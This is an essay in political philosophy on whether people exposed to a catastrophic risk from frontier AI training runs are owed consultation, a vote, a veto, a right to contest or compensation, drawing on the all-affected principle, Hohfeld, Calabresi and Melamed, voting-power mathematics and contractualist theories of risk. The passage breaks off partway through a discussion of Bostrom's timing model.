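# Consultation, vote, veto, contestation and compensation: what people exposed to catastrophic risk are owed

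## The claim to a say, and the people exposed to catastrophic risk

A small number of private companies decide whether to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which the industry calls frontier AI, and how much danger to accept. If one of those systems caused a disaster on the scale that some researchers fear, most of its victims would never have worked for the company, bought its products or lived under the same government. An old idea in political philosophy is that anyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to a say in it. The idea is popular but rather vague. A say can be any recognised standing to influence a decision, block it, challenge it or be compensated for it, and a person may have one of these without any of the others.

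In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. He added that he was uneasy about a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. CBS News' article on the interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, reports that Congress had not yet passed any law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves.

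Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of September 2026 that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt 2026), a column for the conservative site Townhall, argues that voters should not decide on a technology at all. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) objects that Amodei concedes far too little, because a democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology. It cites an exercise in which Anthropic and a non-profit convened around 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out how the company's AI should behave. The company remained free to ignore their answers. Amodei may well mean more than that, since he also told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, though he thought it would take years. Much of the disagreement comes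 from the word "say", which both sides use without specifying what it entitles people to.

### How large the danger is

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm that would kill or permanently disable a large part of humanity, or cause its extinction. Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk from AI, only expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, and for each one in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

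Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel put the average chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons development and the ability to spread themselves. The use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%. When the experts instead assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

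These numbers use a much lower bar for "catastrophic" than the definition above. An outcome counted if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage on a civilisational scale to something like privacy or democratic norms, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it caused enough financial loss. Adding the 18 figures together also doesn't make sense, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

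The panel may also lean towards alarm. Its members rated only their own subjects, so some risks had as few as 34 raters, and some members had put themselves forward. Specialists in a danger often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, though these were for a far worse event, with deaths in the hundreds of millions. In one such tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%, which is far below 21.5% but still extraordinarily high for an industry's product.

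The experts in the same study also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. These ratings matter more than the percentages to the question of who should have a say. Members of the public scored 4 or 5 out of 5 on vulnerability for nearly every risk, but mostly 2 or 3 on responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators scored 4 or 5 on responsibility. One panellist attributed the public's low responsibility score to its lack of "agency and systemic leverage".

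Saeri and colleagues compare that gap with the one in aviation and nuclear power, where the public is also the most vulnerable party and engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm. In those industries, binding standards, enforcement and liability connect the public with the people who manage the risk, but for AI they find such mechanisms "nascent or absent". Airline passengers have no vote on the design of the wing and rarely want one, so vulnerability alone cannot entitle a person to a vote, although passengers can also choose not to fly.

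### One training run

Real decisions about AI involve too many disputed facts to test a principle clearly, so this example stipulates the facts. A company in one country plans a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Everyone agrees that the run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing every person on earth. A woman in another country has no connection with the company. She faces the same risk as everyone else, and if the run succeeds, she may receive some of the benefit, perhaps through better medicines.

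The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, not an estimate. It is one thirtieth of the forecasters' 3%, but their figure covered every system that anyone might build over a century, while this one covers a single run.

The woman is an exposed person, someone who bears a risk created by a decision she did not make. Her risk is also inescapable, because she cannot avoid it by moving house, refusing to use AI or taking precautions without too great a burden. She differs in this from the airline passenger and from people who live beside a chemical plant and could move away at some expense.

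Philosophers and economists judge gambles like this *ex ante*, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how people actually end up. If the woman can expect forty more years of life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them reduces her life expectancy by about two weeks. If success would bring medicines that add a month to her life, the run is a good bet for her ex ante, because her expected gain is about twice her expected loss.

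Judged ex post, the same run gives her an extra month of life in 999 cases out of 1,000, and in those cases she has little to complain about. In the remaining case she loses forty years and everyone else dies too, so no one is left to enjoy a benefit that might offset the loss. If only prospects matter, the company has done her a favour. But anyone who cares about outcomes has to justify that one case to her, and can't do so by citing a month of extra life that she never received.

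Even the favourable reading leaves open whether the company may accept the gamble for the woman. A man who bets his neighbour's savings at excellent odds has still bet money that was not his. The claim to a say concerns the company's right to decide for her, which is a separate question from whether she would be wise to accept the gamble herself.

### Two principles about who has a claim

The all-affected principle supports her most directly. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray introduce it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere from a base in Texas to cool the planet. Some regions prosper and others get worse storms. Even if everyone in the United States favoured the scheme because they expected to gain, the principle would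 still give the losers abroad, and everyone else affected, a claim to influence it.

The Codex of Justinian, a late Roman collection of imperial law, contains an early version of the principle: what touches all similarly must be approved by all (*quod omnes similiter tangit, ab omnibus comprobetur*). Many people credit the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that "everyone who is affected by the decisions of a government should have the right ..."

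Dahl called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he began to doubt it almost immediately. Fung and Gray report three of his worries. School policy and zoning policy affect a city's residents differently, so the principle seems to require a new electorate for every decision. People who pay more tax have more at stake in how a government spends it, which suggests they should have more say. And a friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that people in his country should take part in United States elections because of how those elections affected them.

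The first two worries have much less force in the case of the training run. Everyone alive faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so no one needs to draw up a special electorate or rank people by how much danger they face, although their shares of the benefit will differ. The Roman maxim covers what touches all *similarly*, and this decision fits that word about as well as any could. The friend's half-joke is different, because it is exactly the claim the woman makes. Fung and Gray suggest that what Dahl found absurd may be a merit of the principle when decisions in one country do serious damage in others.

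Dahl's wording also covers only governments, and the company is not one. Read literally, it gives the woman a claim against the government that could have forbidden the run and let it go ahead, but none against the company. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. They disagree about what counts as being affected. Some count any possible effect on any interest, and the philosopher Robert Goodin uses a reading of this kind to argue for a worldwide vote. Others count only effects on fundamental interests. The woman is affected on either view, since her interest is in staying alive.

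It is less settled how much the principle can prove. Fung and Gray write that its most modest use is as a "tripwire": when a decision harms people who had no influence over it, something may be wrong and deserves a closer look. In its most ambitious use, the principle is the foundation of democracy. On the modest reading, the woman's situation calls for an investigation, and the investigators might conclude that she needs something other than a say.

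The rival view is the all-subjected principle, which holds that only the people a decision binds or coerces are entitled to take part in making it. Fung and Gray trace its reasoning to Locke and Rousseau. On this reasoning, a government must justify its power to command people and enforce its commands, and giving those people political rights is a large part of the justification. The principle gives the company's fellow citizens a say in the training run because they live under the laws that permit or forbid it. It gives the woman no say, because neither the company nor its government gives her orders, even though their decisions could kill her.

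Put that way, the principle sounds callous, but its defenders can fairly reply that it settles only who may take part in a decision, not everything people owe one another. If the run wrongs the woman, it may do so by violating a basic right against being endangered, and giving her a vote would not remedy that. Some of Fung and Gray's contributors similarly argue that many apparent breaches of the all-affected principle are really denials of fundamental rights. This reply mostly moves the problem, however, because someone still has to decide whether a 1 in 1,000 chance violates her right, and she has no part in that decision either.

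The all-subjected and all-affected principles may not be rivals. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, develop the most credible account they can of what it is to be subject to a law, and find that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one. This makes sense, since a law affects whoever must obey it. If they are right, being subject to a law is one of several ways to acquire a claim to a say, and anyone who wants to exclude the woman needs a further reason why the way she is affected does not give her one.

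### Five forms of say

Suppose she does have a claim. The classic statements of the all-affected principle disagree about what it is a claim to. The Roman maxim requires everyone to *approve*, which gives each person a veto if they answer one by one, and something more like a vote if they answer as a body. Dahl's right is to *participate* in government, most obviously by voting. Fung and Gray require only that people be able to *influence* the decision. Their list of ways to do so includes speaking at a council meeting, marching in protest and writing an opinion piece, as well as laws that oblige the decider to review how a decision affects others.

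The distance between these readings is enormous. The woman could publish an opinion piece about the training run tomorrow, and on the weakest reading she would then have had some of the influence due to her. On the strongest reading the run could never begin, because somebody among eight billion people would refuse. Most of the possibilities between and around those extremes fall under five forms:

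- Consultation is a duty of the decider to inform the woman, hear her and weigh what she says, while keeping the decision.
- A vote gives her a share, equal or weighted, in the power to make the decision.
- A veto is the power of one person or group, whether the woman alone or her country, to stop a run that others want.
- A right to contest lets her make an independent body review the decision and, if it is faulty, change or suspend it.
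- Compensation is payment or its equivalent, either for bearing the risk before the event or for suffering the harm after it.

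## What each form of say gives its holder

### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

People call all five forms rights, and the word hides most of the differences between them. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for several separate legal relations. He told them apart by asking what each one means for somebody else:

- A claim always comes with another person's duty. If a landowner has a claim that her neighbour stay off her land, the neighbour has a duty to stay off.
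- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. The landowner may walk on her own land because she owes nobody a duty to keep off it.
- A power is the ability to change someone's legal position by choosing to. Anyone who receives an offer to sell a house can create a contract by accepting it. Until the seller withdraws the offer, he is open to having his position changed, and Hohfeld called this a liability.
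- An immunity is protection from another person's power. A stranger cannot sell the landowner's land, although a sheriff with a court order might be able to.

A liberty is weaker than it sounds because other people have no duty to let its holder use it. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, without agreeing not to interfere. He does no wrong by eating it, but they may still hold on to the dish. Similarly, the woman exposed to the training run is free to publish an opinion piece, but the company may throw it away without breaching any duty to her.

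Consultation gives her claims in addition to that liberty, one for each duty the company owes her. The company keeps its liberty to start the run, whatever she tells it.

A vote is a share in a power. The electorate can turn the company's liberty to start the run into a duty not to start it, but the woman cannot do so alone. By herself, she holds mainly a claim to have officials count her ballot.

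A veto is a power to block that she can use alone. It can either let the company proceed unless she objects or make it wait until she agrees, in which case her silence stops the run. The difference hardly matters if everyone on earth holds a veto, since somebody will object, but it matters a great deal if a few governments hold one and some of them never reply. Either version also needs an immunity that prevents the company from cancelling her veto, since she would have very little if the company could cancel it whenever it became inconvenient.

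The right to contest is a power to trigger a review. In Hohfeld's account of innkeepers, an innkeeper has no duty to a traveller who has not arrived, but the traveller creates one by asking for a room and offering to pay. Similarly, the woman's complaint creates a duty for an independent body to examine the decision, but it gives her no power over what that body concludes.

Compensation gives a person exposed to a risk a claim to money but leaves the company that creates the risk free to proceed. She also has a liability in Hohfeld's sense, because the company can expose her to the risk without asking her, as long as it pays.

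Sichelman (2021), in the annotated edition *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, generally endorses Hohfeld's scheme, with some friendly criticism. The scheme can't settle which of these positions the woman ought to have, but it is useful for testing demands for a say that leave the form open. Fung (2013), for example, asks only for influence in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, and he counts influence that is direct, indirect through delegates, or passive through social structures or culture. If the culture of the AI industry made engineers careful about strangers' lives, the woman might have some passive influence, but she would have no claim or power to use if that culture changed.

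### Consent, payment and prohibition

Hohfeld's terms describe the woman's legal position at one moment. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, ask how that position can change hands. When a factory owner wants to pollute and a neighbour wants clean air, the law must first decide which of them is entitled to prevail. Calabresi and Melamed call this right an entitlement, and they describe three kinds of rule the law can use to protect it.

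Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Calabresi and Melamed write that this "gives the seller a veto if the buyer does not offer enough." Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a value that a court or another public body sets. The taker need not negotiate first and, as *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains, can compel the transfer and pay damages. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell the entitlement.

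Suppose the woman is entitled not to face the 1 in 1,000 risk. A property rule gives her a veto, which she may sell or keep. A liability rule gives her compensation, even if it is less than she would have asked for. An inalienability rule prohibits the company from starting the run, even if she agrees to it.

Prohibition protects her life best, but it gives her no say. Even if she would gladly accept the risk for the sake of the medicines, her opinion makes no difference. Prohibition is therefore an alternative to the five forms of say, not a sixth form. People who want a veto over frontier AI may want a prohibition instead.

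The usual argument for liability rules is that consent can be too hard to obtain. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain from a sale. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000 to capture some of the surplus, the sale fails. A public authority can avoid this by taking the land at a price it sets. Obtaining consent for the training run would mean bargaining with 8 billion people rather than 1,000.

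Accidents raise the same problem. If people had a property right not to be accidentally injured, drivers would need to buy permission in advance from everyone they might hit. Calabresi and Melamed contrast the driver with a thief, who knows whom he is going to rob and could have made an offer instead. Like the thief, the AI company knows whom it will endanger, because it will endanger everyone, but like the driver, it has no practical way to negotiate with them all. This difficulty explains why an individual veto is unworkable in the company's case. It does not show that payment is an adequate replacement, since it could equally be a reason to hold a vote or not to start the run.

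Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for inalienability apply here too. One is that a sale may harm people outside it, such as future generations who inherit environmental damage they are "powerless to reverse". Even if every living person sold their consent to the run, nobody born later would have agreed. This argument is harder to apply to extinction, because there would be no later generations, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can lose anything.

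Calabresi and Melamed's analysis of pollution also includes an arrangement that falls between the five forms. In the three familiar arrangements, the neighbour can stop the factory, the factory may pollute but must pay damages, or the factory may pollute freely unless the neighbour pays it to stop. They add a fourth, in which the neighbour can stop the factory but must compensate it. Applied to the training run, this would be a veto that the exposed people could use only if they covered the company's losses, which would suit rich countries much better than poor ones.

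### Who decides, how, and what

Consultation, voting and contestation have no obvious place among these rules, because they concern how people reach a decision. In *Who Should Decide?*, a chapter in Fung and Gray's volume, Valentini (2024) separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. When a university appoints a lecturer, for example, a mix of staff and outside experts makes the choice. They should decide by comparing the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, and they should choose the best one. A committee with the right members and a careful procedure may still hire someone who turns out badly.

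Valentini lists consultation under *how*, along with reasoning and gathering data. A company that consults the woman has accepted a rule about how to decide, but it remains the only decider. A vote changes *who* decides by making her one of the deciders. A veto does too, but only lets her say no. The right to contest adds an independent body as a second decider, but only if she asks for a review. Compensation fits best under *what*, since it makes payment part of the decision's content.

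Sorting the forms matters because Valentini thinks the all-affected principle is a better guide to how people should be included in a decision than to who should be included. Job candidates have more at stake in an appointment than anyone else, but it would be absurd to let them vote on it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point about marriage. A rejected suitor may be heartbroken, but he has no say in whom the other person marries. Valentini adds that the person choosing should still be sensitive to his feelings. On this view, being affected gives someone a better claim to consultation than to a vote. Even consultation isn't always due. An appointment committee owes candidates fair treatment, but it should not give weight to how badly each of them wants the job.

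These examples weaken the woman's claim less than they seem to, because the suitor and the candidate want something that nobody owes them, whereas she only wants to keep her life. Valentini herself argues that no single principle settles who should decide, and that the answer depends on the values at stake and on what is feasible. On that view, a risk of death could help justify a vote, even if being affected is not enough by itself.

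The table compares the five forms as they would apply to the training run.

| Form | When it acts | Does it bind the company? | Whom she must persuade | What she has left if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before the decision | Only to inform her, hear her and weigh her views | The company | A complaint about procedure, useful only if some other body can act on it |
| Vote | When the decision is made | Yes, if the vote is binding | Enough other voters | If her side loses, another vote, if there is one; if the company defies the result, a case for enforcement |
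| Veto | Before the run starts | Yes, it stops the run | Nobody | A case for enforcement by a court or government |
| Right to contest | After the decision, and usefully only before the run starts | Yes, if the reviewing body finds a fault | The reviewing body | An appeal, if the law provides one |
| Compensation | Before the run for the risk, or after it for the harm | To pay, but not to stop | Whoever sets the amount | A debt she can sue for, if she and the courts survive |

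### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Suppose the world's 8 billion people vote on the training run and a simple majority decides. One vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly. The simplest way to estimate the chance of this is to assume that each person votes as if by tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, give the standard approximation for *N* voters:

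*P* ≈ √(2 / π*N*)

The other *N* − 1 voters can vote in 2^(*N* − 1) equally likely combinations, and the formula for *P* approximates the fraction of those combinations that split evenly. With 8 billion voters, *P* is about 0.0000089, or 1 in 112,000. Leaving out children makes little difference, because the chance falls only with the square root of *N*. With 6 billion voters, it would be 1 in 97,000.

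These odds are surprisingly good because they assume that everyone votes by tossing a coin. Among 8 billion coin-tossers, the typical winning margin would be about 90,000 votes, or roughly 0.001% of the total, and real elections are rarely so close. Gelman and his colleagues note that of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives over a century, none ended in a tie. About 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes, which implies that a tie should occur about once in 80,000 elections. It is hard to believe that one voter among 8 billion has nearly as good a chance of being decisive as a voter in a single congressional district.

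Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption that people vote like independent coin tosses. If they did, the percentage margin between two parties would shrink in proportion to *N*^−0.5 as the number of voters, *N*, grew. In state results from US presidential elections between 1960 and 2000, the best-fitting exponent was only −0.16. Other American and European elections also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5. Margins shrink more slowly than coin tosses predict because events such as a recession or a scandal push many voters the same way at once. When Gelman and colleagues removed the national swings from the data and shuffled congressional districts at random between imaginary states, the exponent was −0.494, close to the −0.5 expected from coin tosses.

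In their more general formula, the chance is *p*(0.5)/*N*, where *p*(0.5) is the probability density of the "yes" share at one half, a measure of how likely a very close result is. If 50% of the world is forecast to vote for the run, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the density is about 8 and the woman's chance of deciding the vote is about 1 in 1 billion, some 9,000 times smaller than the coin-toss figure. If the forecast is 60% with the same error, her chance falls to about 1 in 7 billion.

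Weighting the coins slightly while keeping the votes independent has an even larger effect. If each coin lands on "yes" 51% of the time, the chance of an even split has nearly 700,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The figure of 1 in 112,000 therefore holds only if opinion is perfectly balanced and people vote independently, and neither is likely in a worldwide vote on AI.

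The assumption also affects how much a single vote is worth to someone who wants to save lives. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If the chance that one vote decides the outcome is the coin-toss figure, switching a vote from "yes" to "no" would prevent about 71 of those expected deaths. If that chance is 1 in 1 billion, the switch would prevent less than one hundredth of an expected death.

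By the same measure, consultation gives the woman zero formal power, because nothing she says can change what the company is allowed to do. A veto would let her block the run even if everyone else wanted it, but not make it happen, whereas a voter has a tiny chance of tipping the result either way. She can still have influence without formal power, since a good argument that reaches the right engineer could easily affect the decision more than one vote in 8 billion.

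A vote can carry no power. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx describe four voters with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes in an election decided by a majority of the 29 votes. Any two of the three largest voters can form a majority, so the voter with 2 votes never affects the outcome, and the voter with 12 has no more power than the voter with 6. Anyone who offers the exposed people a weighted vote should have to show how often it could change a result, as well as its weight.

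Votes may have value even when they almost never decide anything. Valentini doubts that taking part preserves the autonomy of people on the losing side, who must still obey a decision they think is mistaken. She thinks it more likely that voting expresses people's equal status and helps them feel that the decision is partly theirs. Those are real benefits, but they don't protect the woman from the run.

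### Where the forms meet

An advisory referendum is a consultation in the form of a vote. However many billions of people take part, the result doesn't change the company's legal position. Political pressure can still make the result binding in practice. The 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union was not legally binding, but the government treated the result as an instruction. Valentini, an Italian citizen who was living in Britain, writes that she had no say in the decision and found her exclusion troubling. Legally, she had missed only a chance to give advice. Her complaint makes more sense if everyone expected the government to obey the result, so whether a referendum counts as a vote depends partly on what the decider has promised to do with the result.

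A group of voters can hold a veto that none of its members has. Suppose the run needs two thirds of the world's votes, and one country's citizens have 40% of them. If they all vote no, they stop the run however everyone else votes. But each citizen has only a vote, and if a sixth of the country's citizens vote yes along with the rest of the world, the run goes ahead. If the country's government casts all 40% as a block, the government holds the veto, and a citizen has only whatever say she has over her government.

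An injunction, a court order to stop doing something, can be a form of either veto or contestation. In Calabresi and Melamed's pollution example, a neighbour who is entitled to an injunction can stop the factory or sell his permission, so he has a veto that a court enforces. If the court first examines whether a company's decision was faulty, and may refuse the order, the person seeking it has only a right to contest. A rule that automatically suspended an activity whenever anyone filed a complaint would create a temporary veto, which might become permanent if people could file one complaint after another.

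Payments are the easiest to confuse, because the same sum can buy consent or follow a decision already made. The difference is what happens if the woman refuses the money. If the run stops, she had a veto and the company was trying to buy it. If the run goes ahead and she is paid anyway, she had a claim to compensation. If the company offers her $1,000 now but will otherwise start the run regardless and pay what a tribunal awards, she gives no real consent even if she signs. Calabresi and Melamed use a similar distinction to explain why the law punishes a thief who is willing to pay for what he took. If he had to pay only its value, he could turn every property rule into a liability rule whenever he liked. A company that starts the run without the consent it needed, and then pays everyone a fair price, has likewise turned their veto into a claim to compensation.

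## Justifying a catastrophic risk to each person exposed

A fair price does not settle whether the company was entitled to take the risk. That depends on what makes it wrong to endanger people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it, a view philosophers call contractualism.

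According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, people compare their reasons one by one, and each may object to a principle only on her own behalf, not on behalf of a group. A reasonable person who would suffer under a principle withdraws her objection if every alternative would burden someone else more. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives a case in which we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. Utilitarians, who add up everyone's well-being, would let Ann die to prevent enough headaches, but contractualists would save her however many there were, because no headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as hers.

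This initially supports the complaint of the woman exposed to the training run. The company cannot defend her death by adding up small improvements in 8 billion other lives, and needs a reason that it could give to her. But she faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, not certain death, and contractualists disagree about how much that weakens her complaint.

### Complaints about risk

The Encyclopedia describes a man called Bob, whose life in a large city is much easier because people drive. While Bob is walking his dog, a careful driver hits and kills him. As things turned out, Bob would have been better off if the city had banned cars, and an early death is a stronger complaint than anyone else's inconvenience. He could therefore reject any principle that permits driving. Almost every useful but risky activity kills somebody if enough people are involved, so this reasoning would prohibit nearly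 all such activities.

Contractualists can't easily leave risk to another theory, because a theory that covered only harms that are certain to occur would apply to few actions. Rüger quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that even someone who aims a gun and pulls the trigger is not certain to hurt anyone, because the gun could misfire.

Bob's complaint is *ex post*, since it depends on how his life actually went. Scanlon favoured this reading in 1998. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued that his theory is extremely demanding, but suggested that while so many people are in desperate need, any theory based on people's equal moral status would be. Scanlon later changed his position and credited a draft by Johann Frick, who defends an *ex ante* reading. On Frick's view, the strength of a complaint is proportional to the probability of the harm, so a 1 in 1,000 risk of death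 gives the woman a complaint one thousandth as strong as the one she would have against certain death.

Rüger sets out Frick's main example, a virus that will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, and we know who they are.

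On the ex post reading, we should choose Vaccine 1, because someone will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. Frick would choose Vaccine 2. If we were treating Ann alone and valued life with a paralysed leg at 8 out of 10, Vaccine 1 would give her an expected value of 8 and Vaccine 2 would give her 9.99. The same is true of every other child. We could tell each family, including any whose child died, that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had, but we couldn't say that to the families of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 was sure to fail.

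This argument is persuasive, but it may justify too much. If everyone faces the same odds, approving whatever improves each person's prospects looks much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which contractualism was supposed to replace. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, treats this problem and Bob's complaint as the two sides of a dilemma. He chooses the ex ante reading and argues that it can still rule out the objectionable ways of adding up different people's gains and losses.

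The ex ante reading has the opposite problem when people face different odds. In an example the Encyclopedia adapts from Rahul Kumar and Ashford, Jeb, an Amish farmer, wants nothing to do with modern life but lives under a flight path, where falling debris might kill him. Flying gives him a risk and no benefit, so he can object even before anything falls. The best reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that lets everyone pursue their own aims even if they impose small risks on one another. That reply is much less convincing for the training run, because hardly anyone will ever use a freedom to risk every life on earth.

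Rüger's own objection involves a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot the one weak box, made of ordinary glass, and kill the hostage inside, or shoot the 25 boxes of heavy glass, whose debris will permanently disfigure the others. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, we should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Rüger values a disfigured life at 9.5 out of 10, so each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others. On the ex ante reading, we may therefore let one hostage die to spare the rest from disfigurement. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that acceptable.

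Frances Kamm's ambulance example raises a similar doubt. Many people would let ambulances speed if speeding saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Far fewer would forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian in the road when braking would mean that five patients die.

Sophia Reibetanz describes 100 workers in a field with a hidden mine. Only one other person, Z, can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give Z pneumonia. Otherwise the mine will certainly give one worker an injury ten times worse than pneumonia. If we discount each worker's complaint for their 1% risk of injury, it is only a tenth as strong as Z's, so Z may leave the mine armed. James replies that we should not discount the workers' claims in this way, because they need an easy rescue.

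Rüger would keep the ex post reading but consider how likely it is that somebody will end up with a decisive complaint, an approach he compares to one by Michael Otsuka. Suppose we can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but the chance that it would save at least two is only about 60%. Frick would rescue Jones, because no future miner has a claim nearly as strong. With 1,000 future miners and 20 expected deaths, Frick concedes that his view "goes too far" and needs to be supplemented by other moral principles.

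### Separate deaths and a shared death

Suppose two gambles each expose a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The risks are independent in the first gamble, while in the second either everyone dies or no one does. In both, each person who survives gets the same small benefit.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
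| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 36.8% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 63.2% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that ten or more people die | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 10^6,000,000 | 1 in 1 million |

On the ex ante reading, these gambles are equivalent if all that matters is each person's own prospect. On Rüger's version of the ex post reading, the shared risk is preferable, because independent risks are about 632,000 times more likely to leave somebody with a complaint about a lost life. If the shared gamble goes wrong, it creates a million such complaints, but none is stronger than a single person's would have been.

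There is something to be said for preferring a gamble that could wipe out a whole city to one that exposes each resident to an independent risk, even though this seems perverse. When the risks are independent, the survivors benefit from a practice that killed other people. This can't happen when the risk is shared, because either everyone survives or everyone dies.

But a person can care about more than her own survival. Suppose a mother and her son are both among the million. With independent risks, the chance that both die is one in a trillion, and the chance that exactly one dies is about two in a million. With a shared risk, either both die or neither does, and the chance that both die is one in a million. The mother has a reason to prefer the shared risk if she dreads outliving her son, but a reason to prefer independent risks if she mainly wants him to outlive her.

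Scanlon would not settle the matter by either mother's preference, because he asks what people in her position generally have reason to want. Most people probably want their children, their town or their work to survive them, which gives each of them an extra complaint about dying together. On the ex ante reading, the gambles are otherwise equal, so even a slight extra complaint makes the shared risk worse. On Rüger's reading, the extra complaint would have to make up for a difference of 632,000 to 1.

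Contractualism has a harder time accounting for the loss of all later generations. People who will live near a leaking power plant in 200 years can object to it because they will exist and suffer from it. Extinction would leave nobody to object, and Scanlon does not accept objections based only on how bad an outcome is. Derek Parfit proposed that living people should be able to cite impartial reasons, including the well-being of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this might abandon the spirit of the theory. Scanlon himself says that contractualism covers only what we owe to one another, so extinction could be terrible for reasons outside it.

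The training run is a shared risk on a larger scale, so the two readings disagree much less about it. The chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that the woman dies, 1 in 1,000, so Frick's discount and Rüger's give the same figure. The glass boxes are also no longer a problem for the ex ante reading, since no one is in a weaker box than anyone else. On a stricter ex post view, the facts determine whether an agent did the right thing, so the company acts rightly if everybody lives and wrongs everybody if they die. This view gives little guidance to anyone deciding whether to start the run.

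It may also matter whether the 1 in 1,000 is an objective risk or an estimate made with limited knowledge. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, which defends a third reading, argues for discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by such estimates. Whether a particular AI design would kill everyone may already be a fixed fact that its engineers have failed to work out, like a crack in a bridge that nobody has inspected. In that case, the 1 in 1,000 measures their ignorance, which is a doubtful reason to discount her complaint.

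### The same gamble at 20 and at 80

People can share a risk equally and still have very different amounts to lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argues that building it is "like undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

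His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. If it went well, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years of life on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

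(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

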